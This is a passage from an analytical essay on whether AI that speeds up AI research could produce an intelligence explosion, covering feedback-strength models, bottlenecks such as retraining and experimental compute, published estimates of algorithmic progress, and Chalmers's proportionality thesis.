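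Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects AI researchers to find algorithms that need far less data. He argues that human learning shows this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed vastly more practice. But the teenager had already spent about 17 years learning how objects and other people move, so 20 hours understates what she needed. And although her example shows that such learning is possible, it doesn't show that an AI doing research would discover how to do it within months.

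Premise 5 depends less on the amount of data than on how long it takes to collect. A laboratory's records of code and experiments are ready to use, which favours Davidson's argument on AI research. Reed's argument is stronger for chipmaking and other physical work, where researchers may have no choice but to wait for missing results.

### Slower spending and slower progress

Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, and his argument about the cost of reinforcement learning supports this. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers had been increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. Ord calculated that once post-training compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase would require a 5.5-fold larger budget. If budgets grow fivefold a year, that would take a little over a year, so post-training compute would grow about a third as fast as before.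 In September 2025, Epoch AI thought the rapid growth could last little more than another year, which fits Ord's date.

Neither METR's time horizons nor the Epoch Capabilities Index had clearly slowed by autumn 2026, but that can't refute a forecast about 2027. The stronger argument against Ord is that the physical expansion is continuing. Training runs appear to have grown more slowly than the stock of chips for a while, which would leave laboratories room to make them larger. SpaceX alone plans to invest $278 billion in its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua. Better training methods could also reduce the resources needed for each gain, as they did for GPT-5. Ord's argument gives good reason to expect one recent source of progress to weaken, but much less reason to expect overall progress to slow on schedule.

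Spending may soon stop growing. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* forecasts that the largest cloud companies will invest $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then roughly the same each year to 2030. But such forecasts have recently been much too low. Analysts' consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

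Computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose the world's stock has tripled in the past year to 100 units, 67 of which are new. If annual spending stays the same and chips give 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year, buyers add 87, 113 and 147 units over the next three years. The stock then reaches 447 units if no chips wear out, compared with 2,700 if it had continued to triple every year.

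Algorithms could improve in the meantime. If efficiency rose fourfold a year, the rate Ball quotes from Amodei, the stock's effective computing power would grow about sixfold in the third year of flat spending, compared with twelvefold a year while the stock was tripling. Growth would be markedly slower but far from stopping. But if Pachocki is right that better algorithms depend on more compute for experiments, efficiency would rise more slowly too.

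## Economic models of AI that speeds up AI research

If spending on chips levels off, AI progress will depend more on better algorithms, and AI systems will probably do a growing share of the work to find them. This need not lead to runaway progress, since many technologies help to improve themselves without it. Engineers design computer chips on computers, for example, but the chip industry has still needed more and more researchers to keep its products improving at the same rate.

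Whether such a loop runs away depends on its strength, which economists can express as a single number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard model of research to AI and works out how large that number has to be for the loop to run away.

### A model in which ideas get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying model in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes its central equation as

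d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Jones used *A* for the level of technology, but Cunningham and colleagues use it for algorithmic efficiency, so *A* doubles when the same capability takes half the training compute. The left side is the speed at which *A* rises. *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

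Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β), which falls as *A* rises unless *L* rises too. If β is 0.5, a team that has made its algorithms four times as efficient will improve them at half its original percentage rate. If λ is also 0.5, the team would have to become four times as large to return to the original rate. In this model, technology never produces runaway growth by itself, and even steady growth requires an ever larger number of researchers.

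### Adding AI to the loop

Cunningham and colleagues add a second variable, AI capability, which depends on efficiency and training compute. Capability and human labour together produce better algorithms. A gain in efficiency therefore affects later gains both directly and through capability.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. Suppose efficiency rises by 1 per cent while the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. The direct effect changes the speed of further improvement by *a* per cent, where *a* is Jones's 1 − β. Capability also rises by *m* per cent, and each extra per cent of capability raises the speed of improvement by *n* per cent. The total feedback strength is

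*e* = *a* + *m* × *n*

If more loops lead from efficiency back to efficiency, the rule is to multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the products.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the speed of improvement divided by *A*. When *A* rises by 1 per cent, the speed rises by *e* per cent, so the growth rate changes by roughly *e* − 1 per cent. As *A* rises, the growth rate therefore falls if *e* is below 1, stays constant if *e* is exactly 1, and rises if *e* is above 1. In the last case, progress accelerates without any more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

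With made-up values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.5 for *m* and 0.8 for *n*, *e* is 0.8. AI doubles the feedback from 0.4 to 0.8, so progress is faster than with people alone, but growth still fades. To keep growth steady, capability would have to be 50% more useful to research, with *n* at 1.2. The claim that AI can improve AI only means that *m* × *n* is above zero. Good's 1965 argument gives no reason to think that *e* exceeds 1.

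Many models of an intelligence explosion use a simpler loop in which AI has already replaced the human researchers. Research labour is then the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run, which is its stock of chips multiplied by their efficiency. Putting that into Jones's equation gives *e* = 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that the gain from adding researchers outweighs the slowdown from problems getting harder. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because it describes more AI labour rather than smarter AI. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because a laboratory could also use its AI researchers to make the next ones more intelligent.

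### The same first year, three futures

If the feedback strength stays constant, efficiency follows

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*e*

where *c* is a constant. The time for *A* to double is the integral of 1/(*cA*^*e*) between *A* and 2*A*. Starting from a level twice as high multiplies that integral by 2^(1−*e*), so each doubling takes 2^(1−*e*) times as long as the last. At an *e* of 0.8 this factor is about 1.15, and at 1.2 it is about 0.87. The table shows how many years it takes to reach various levels if the first doubling takes one year.

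| Efficiency compared with the start | *e* = 0.8 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 32 times | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| About 1,000 times | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| About 1 million times | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Without limit | never | never | 7.7 |

In the last column, the doubling times keep shrinking, from 1 year to 0.87 to 0.76 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 7.7 years. Under the equation, efficiency therefore passes every finite level within that time. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth of this kind.

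The world could still change enormously under "fading" growth, because only the percentage rate falls. At an *e* of 0.8, *A* rises as roughly the fifth power of time, so each year adds more than the year before.

### Why no real system gets to infinity

Ord is not sure that anybody in the field expects a real system to follow the last column to its end. Efficiency has a limit, because a training run needs at least one arithmetic operation. Grok 4's took about 5 × 10^26, so 89 doublings would reach that limit. In the last column, the 89th doubling ends about 18 minutes before the 7.7 years are over. Real progress would stop well before that. Ord lists several lower limits, such as gaps in the training data and the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do.

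His main objection is that the equation leaves out the time it takes to build a successor. Improvement in the equation is continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *e* is 2, with d*A*/d*t* equal to *A*² per year. The continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If a laboratory instead releases one system a year, and each release adds *A*², *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fifth year. Growth still speeds up every year, but *A* never becomes infinite.

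Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of self-improvement the generation time. To reach infinity by some date, a laboratory would need to complete infinitely many generations before that date, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. In a toy model from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers running on the chips they improve. Each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next, so doublings take two years, then one, then half a year, and infinitely many would fit into four years. For this to happen, a chip factory would eventually have to produce a new generation of chips in seconds.

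If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth speeds up only until generations reach that minimum. Each generation then multiplies *A* by the same factor, so growth continues at a constant but much higher percentage rate until it approaches a ceiling. Ord finds this sequence quite plausible but not reassuring, because research at ten times the human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year even without further acceleration.

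### Retraining from scratch

Training is one likely source of such a minimum, because AI researchers who find a better algorithm may have to train a new model before they benefit from it. Tom Davidson considered how much this matters in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

His central guess is that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. This corresponds to an *e* of 1.2, because the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*e*−1). But doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires halving the training time. A laboratory can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, rather than a better one with the same compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead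 of five, and *e* falls to about 1.17. In the table's last column, the total would rise from 7.7 to 9.2 years.

Retraining delays acceleration by about a fifth but doesn't stop it. The delay is proportionally greater for the most extreme explosions. If one doubling of software would otherwise have doubled the pace, with retraining it takes two doublings.

Davidson's spreadsheet model gives longer delays because it starts with AI research already automated but training runs still lasting 100 days. In one scenario, an explosion that would have taken 8 months takes 27 months when retraining is included, or 16 if the initial training run lasts 30 days. He concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already shortened to about a month, or there are large gains from methods that need no retraining, such as better prompts, better tool use and more efficient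 inference.

The one-fifth figure also assumes that halving the arithmetic in training halves the time it takes. If much of the training consists of steps that must be done in sequence, extra chips can't shorten it enough, and Forethought acknowledges in its note that the delay could then be much greater. Davidson and Ord agree more than they seem to, because Davidson asks whether progress still accelerates while training is getting shorter, whereas Ord asks what happens when it can't get any shorter.

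### Bottlenecks

Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticities in these calculations to change as some inputs become abundant and others don't. How fast the elasticities fall depends on how well one input can replace another.

Human labour is the easiest case to calculate, using Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. Suppose AI does 95 per cent of the research and people still choose directions at human speed. At first, a 1 per cent gain in AI's speed makes the whole process about 0.95 per cent faster. Once AI works ten times as fast as people did, the same gain adds only 0.66 per cent, and at a hundred times as fast it adds 0.16 per cent. If *e* starts at 1.2, with 0.8 of that coming from AI, and AI's contribution falls in the same proportion, *e* would drop below the feedback threshold of 1 by the time AI works ten times as fast, even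 if nothing went wrong.

Limited compute for experiments could have the same effect. A thousand artificial researchers who share enough chips for ten experiments may choose better experiments than ten researchers would, but they can't run more of them. The artificial researchers also need inference compute. This bottleneck can ease if AI reduces the compute needed to run models, because the same chips can then run more researchers, who can look for further savings. Cunningham and colleagues count this as another loop that could push a system past the threshold when the main loop falls short. They consider it weak at present because, in a METR experiment, agents given more money to spend on a research task soon found little more.

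If data or training compute ran short, more efficient algorithms would improve capability less. Beren Millidge attributes most algorithmic progress to better data. If that is right, algorithms can't advance much without it. Ho and colleagues (2024) argue that most new algorithms let a model learn more from the data it has, which would make data less of a limit.

Training compute matters if new algorithms only pay off in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that this has mostly been true of past progress, and Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with

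capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. A stroke of genius by an artificial researcher would then sit unused. Laboratories may, however, have found algorithms suited to large runs because large runs were what they were doing. A laboratory stuck with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small ones. The historical record can't rule that out, since no leading laboratory has had to try.

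Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test several improvements one after another. AI experiments also contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need some way to avoid repeating each other's work and to learn from each other's results.

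The outcome then depends on how quickly tools for dividing and combining the work improve. If they keep up with the number of researchers, the standard prediction holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still comes, but later. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately, which should allow far larger teams than people can manage, but the copies also share the same blind spots.

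### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The argument could also fail if capability is not a single quantity. Finding more efficient algorithms may require only narrow skills, such as writing code and tuning programs against a measurable target. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which matters to the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability is part of the self-improvement loop, so efficiency could accelerate while broad capability improved at its usual pace or more slowly.

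Broad capability accelerates only if *e* plus a second term exceeds 1. The second term measures how the link from efficiency to broad capability changes as efficiency rises. Suppose *e* is 1.2, but the link weakens by 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency. The second term is then −0.4, and the sum is 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by about 15 per cent and lowers the growth rate of broad capability by about 13 per cent. A laboratory could therefore measure accelerating efficiency while its models improved more and more slowly at tasks such as managing a hospital or judging a philosophical argument.

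Premise 5, that each gain in AI brings the next one sooner, could therefore come true in a form that does little to support premise 3, that AI passes the best humans. This fits Salvaggio's complaint about progress on tasks that a machine can grade. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, but they don't rule out a spillover into other abilities. A system working on efficiency might find a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

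AI will also help with some algorithms more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that process by a factor of 10, the total falls from 100 to 55. If AI cuts it by a factor of 100, the total is still 50.5. The total can't fall below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt".

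A spurt can also end at a natural limit. If the low-level code for a chip's basic operations already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, perfecting the code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as the code for running a finished model, and less with new architectures, which take expensive training runs to test. If so, the first big gains would come from the work that is easiest for AI, and would be a poor guide to progress on the rest.

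### Revenue, chips and other industries

Everything so far holds the supply of chips constant. But better AI also earns money, and money buys chips for training and experiments. To include this, Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition for acceleration. Leaving out data, and assuming that training compute raises capability as strongly as efficiency does, it becomes

*mn*/(1 − *a*) + *vm* + *vmk*/(1 − *a*) > 1

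Here *v* is the percentage rise in revenue from a 1 per cent rise in capability, and *k* is the percentage gain in the speed of algorithmic progress from 1 per cent more research compute. The first term is the algorithmic loop, relative to the gap between the direct effect and 1. The second term is the extra training compute that revenue pays for, and the third is the extra research compute.

With the values that gave an *e* of 0.8, the first term is 0.67, which is below the threshold for acceleration. If *v* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.3, the other terms add 0.25 and 0.125, bringing the total to 1.04, just over the threshold. Two feedback processes that would each fade alone can therefore accelerate together. This acceleration needs a growing supply of chips, but Cunningham and colleagues still call it self-sustaining because the income from better AI pays for them.

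The revenue can be one company's or the whole economy's. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the company-sized loop is already operating, and Anthropic's growth supports this view. But while one company can buy more chips without raising their price much, a whole industry can't, and chip rental prices have already been rising. As prices rise, the same percentage increase in revenue buys less computing power, which weakens the loop. Loops through the whole economy also take longer because they require new factories and power stations.

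*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several industries that improve one another. For example, a 1 per cent gain in software might speed up software research by 0.6 per cent and chip research by 0.5 per cent, while a 1 per cent gain in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6 per cent and software research by 0.5 per cent. Growth in either field alone would fade, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both advance by 1 per cent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, so growth accelerates. With any number of fields, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of these elasticities exceeds 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network amplifies a gain.

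In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors. The equations reached infinity within six years. This result held despite bottlenecks as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough. It depends heavily on that condition because every task left to people slows the rest, as in the Amdahl example. Trammell's and Ord's objections also apply to the timing, since limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once and the time needed to build each generation could both delay an explosion or prevent its last part.

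Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that individual feedback loops could sustain acceleration on their own: about 50 per cent for software research, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. Trammell's distinction between goods and ideas helps explain this order. A manufacturer can make twice as many chips by doubling every input and repeating the same process, but a laboratory gains nothing by making the same discovery twice. However, chip production is also the loop that has to wait for construction.

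### What a measured value can reveal

Measuring *e* today would not settle whether an explosion is coming. A value of 1.1 could reflect a temporary growth spurt, and even a value that stayed above 1 would not guarantee an explosion. Ord gives the example of a quantity *A* that grows at a rate of *A* × log *A*. Its feedback strength is always above 1 but falls steadily towards 1, and *A* grows faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. A value of 0.9 would not rule out an explosion either, because *e* could rise as AI took over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts current feedback below the threshold, with signs that it is strengthening.

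Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it, as Lewis's argument about benchmarks implies. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Algorithmic efficiency has a natural unit, the compute a developer saves, but the narrow kind of acceleration could appear in that measure alone.

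Even on the right scale, the early difference is small. If the first doubling takes a year, after 1.87 years efficiency has risen fourfold with an *e* of 1.2 and 3.4-fold with an *e* of 0.8. Published estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ by much more than that.

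## Estimates of how strong the feedback is

Nobody has measured the feedback strength directly. Cunningham and colleagues split it into three factors that outsiders can at least try to estimate. The strength *e* exceeds 1, so that progress sustains its own acceleration, exactly when

*r* × *u* × *m* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, the percentage by which a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when its research effort rises by 1 per cent. Effort is a single measure that combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. The variable *u* is the percentage rise in effort when AI capability rises by 1 per cent, and *m* is the percentage rise in capability when efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

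### How fast algorithms improve

Because researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, they take the total gain in capability, subtract the part due to extra training compute, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Any error in the compute figures therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues (2024) looked only at pretraining and found that efficiency grew threefold a year, meaning that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell to a third each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite two later estimates for the whole training process, including post-training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated in 2025 that efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, and Anson Ho estimated in 2026 that it grew tenfold a year.

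A rough calculation shows how estimates can differ so much. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 15 points when training compute grows tenfold. The best score has also been rising by about 15 points a year, as if compute grew tenfold annually. If training compute was actually flat, better algorithms must account for the whole tenfold gain. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year, algorithms account for a threefold gain, and if it grew fivefold, a twofold gain. Choosing between these answers requires knowing the training compute of recent models, which the leading laboratories no longer disclose.

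The rate also depends on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested individual innovations in pretraining and found that most gave small savings in compute that were about the same at every scale. Together these came to less than a tenfold saving, roughly 10 per cent of the total improvement (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. Two changes that save more as models get larger made up 88 per cent. These were the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the switch from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's.

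Some of the measured progress in algorithms can therefore come from growth in compute. Suppose a new design needs 10^20 FLOP to match the old one at 10^22, and 10^25 to match it at 10^27.5. The saving is 100-fold at the smaller scale and about 300-fold at the larger. A laboratory that adopts the new design and then only buys more chips will appear to keep improving its algorithms, although its researchers have discovered nothing more. The measured rate also depends on which old design is used for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues give the growth rates from this work as 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier.

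Cunningham and colleagues also note that better algorithms reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, by about 2.5-fold a year, or 700-fold by 2026. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, but the second fits their suggestion that laboratories could find better algorithms for small runs if they had to.

A single efficiency figure also combines progress that makes existing abilities cheaper with progress towards new ones. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of distillation, which greatly reduces the cost of matching the best model but does less to produce a better one. Self-improvement needs progress towards new abilities, so the highest efficiency estimates may overstate the progress that matters for the feedback.

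### How fast research effort grows

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the return to research is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. If effort triples each year, a threefold yearly increase in efficiency gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.0. A tenfold increase gives ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how fast effort grows by weighting the growth of each input by its share of research spending. They reason that a laboratory would shift money from salaries to chips if another dollar of chips gained it more than another dollar of salaries. If salaries are a third of spending and compute is the rest, and staff grow 2.5-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, then effort grows about threefold a year, which is the figure they use.

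But the actual shares are unknown, and OpenAI's compute has grown closer to fourfold a year, which would lower the return in the same example from 1.0 to 0.9. The data also lack the cost of running AI researchers, which is an even larger gap. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If an input that made up only 5 per cent of spending grew at that pace for a year while the others tripled, total effort would grow 4.5-fold.

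The method also assumes steady growth, which is doubtful. When research effort suddenly grows faster, efficiency growth takes time to catch up, so dividing efficiency growth by effort growth makes research look less productive than it is. The method is therefore least reliable if AI has recently begun to add a lot of research labour, which is when people most want an estimate.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

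Past returns are a guide to future returns only if extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Suppose labour and experimental compute start out equally important. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 2, multiplying labour by 100 while compute stays fixed raises research effort 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, the same increase in labour less than doubles research effort.

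Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used changes in the price of compute relative to researchers. If that relative price halves and a laboratory more than doubles its compute per researcher, it is treating the two as substitutes. A smaller increase suggests that they are complements.

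The two fitted versions of the model gave opposite results. Labour and compute are substitutes in the baseline version but complements in the second, which accounts for the size of the most advanced models. That size matters if researchers need to test ideas on models close to the frontier. If frontier models have become ten times larger, a laboratory with ten times the compute can run no more of these experiments than before.

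Data on four companies over eleven years are not enough to decide between the versions, and historical data may never be enough. Which version is right depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. In trials by Khatri and colleagues, this varied by training method.

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill called for experiments to settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or reducing the cost by using AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest option would be a survey, in which a laboratory could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

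It would be hard to tell the two cases apart from survey answers. In the example above, doubling only the number of researchers raises effort by 46 per cent if σ is 2 and by 33 per cent if it is 0.5, and few managers could guess precisely enough to separate those figures. The difference only becomes obvious with a very large increase in labour, so an experiment with thousands of AI agents is more promising than a survey.

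*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but leaves out experimental compute by design. It therefore can't rule out the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were looking for.

### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 and took *m* from the relationship between compute and ECI scores. They defined capability so that its natural logarithm rises by 1 with each ECI point, which gives an *m* of about 6.5. Acceleration is then self-sustaining if *u* > 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

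The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold rise in productivity. A fourfold rise spread evenly over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a gain of about 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise.

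Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to work done by people, which is one input to research, so the effect on total effort should be smaller. The survey and the 16-point gap concern different models. These errors mostly make the feedback look stronger than it is, which supports the conclusion that it was below the threshold.

The efficiency figure could reverse that conclusion. The table keeps the other assumptions, with effort tripling every year and *m* at 6.5.

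| Growth of efficiency a year | Return to research | Gain per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach, small scale) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach, frontier scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (Ho, 2026) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the last estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough. That estimate may be wrong, but it means the published evidence doesn't establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

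An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold rise came in the last six, the gain would be 4 per cent per point at first and 18 per cent more recently, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

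*m* is the best measured of the three factors, but the estimate assumes that better algorithms help exactly as much as a matching increase in compute. Gundlach's findings weaken that assumption. A comparison of models from different years can also count gains from better algorithms as gains from compute, unless it corrects for release dates. The ECI's arbitrary unit is less of a problem, because stretching the scale would change *u* and *m* in opposite directions and leave their product the same.

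Cunningham and colleagues also estimate *u* without staff surveys, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the value of better AI relative to more copies of it. Older data from Epoch AI imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. At 30 per cent, a laboratory would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, while at 15 per cent even the whole budget would fall just short. The data come from two studies of different tasks and generations of models, so they are a poor basis for a forecast, but they are a reason to watch how fast the part of the budget spent on running AI researchers grows.

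### Naam's larger gap

At 9 per cent per point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56, so the feedback would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself. In September, the futurist Ramez Naam used the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and concluded that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong.

A gap of that size follows if research effort depends only partly on people. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If AI multiplies only that third, a fourfold rise in people's productivity leaves the feedback about 5 times too weak. A twofold rise, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, leaves it about 11 times too weak. Limiting the gain to people's share is a fairer reading of the survey than applying the fourfold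 figure to all research. But this calculation still assumes a return of 1.0, and the gap would be half as large with Ho's estimate of efficiency growth.

Naam argues more broadly that improving AI brings diminishing returns at every step, and that full automation would not remove them. He admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data. In October, his *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* extended the argument to large numbers of agents working in parallel. They can solve many problems faster, he wrote, but experiments suggest that adding more agents soon stops helping with harder problems.

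The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published both essays, remained agnostic because Naam's case rests on many assumptions. In November he set out the debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. He reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He expects that once AI matches the best researchers, each artificial researcher will do about 50 times as much work a week as a human.

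Patel's argument is a good reason not to project today's *u* into the future, because one more point of capability could matter far more once AI can do the whole job. But how much faster research would go also depends on whether labour and experimental compute are substitutes or complements. In the earlier example, 50 times the labour raises effort about 16-fold if they are substitutes and only about twofold if they are complements. Patel and Naam could therefore agree on how capable AI will become at research and still disagree about whether an explosion will follow.

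Naam's estimate and the calibration that Cunningham and colleagues published in September both predate METR's November assessment that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of improvement at Anthropic. Many forecasters then revised their dates, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Neither the revised dates nor the doubled pace is a new estimate of the feedback. A laboratory can also speed up because it spends more, or because of a temporary growth spurt. To update the calibration, researchers would need to know how much each recent gain in capability added to research effort.

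### What laboratories could publish

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask first for the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies. Outsiders could calculate it from the training compute, including post-training, of models released since 2024. They could also test for Gundlach's effect if the companies measured efficiency at several scales.

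They also want to know how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how each part has changed. Figures for total spending would help too, but only with a suitable price index, because chips get cheaper quickly while salaries don't. Staff numbers should separate researchers from other employees.

The largest gap in the evidence is how much AI itself contributes to technical advances. A company could publish the share of its advances that AI produced, or run a randomised trial in which some researchers use an older model and others a newer one. The effect would be hard to detect if the models were only one ECI point apart. With models five points apart, a gain of 15 per cent per point would roughly double productivity, while a gain of 9 per cent would raise it by about half. The trial would measure only how much faster people work,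 so the company would also have to publish its spending shares to show how much faster its research was going.

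## Philosophical arguments about how far self-improvement could go

If the laboratories published all these figures, outsiders would know how strongly AI feeds back into AI research today, but not what would happen with machines that nobody has built. Philosophers and AI researchers were arguing about such machines long before there was anything to measure.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

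The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful version of Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will come, that it will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

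The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether people make the first AI by an extendible method, meaning one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at reproduction, and a perfect software copy of a brain would be only as clever as the original. But engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Scaling laws suggest that language models come from an extendible method, at least as measured by their loss.

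Chalmers's argument from AI+ to AI++ depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

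Even the first case is an explosion only if the generations come quickly. If each took a year, the hundredfold rise would take half a century. Chalmers therefore adds that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain, and he treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities.

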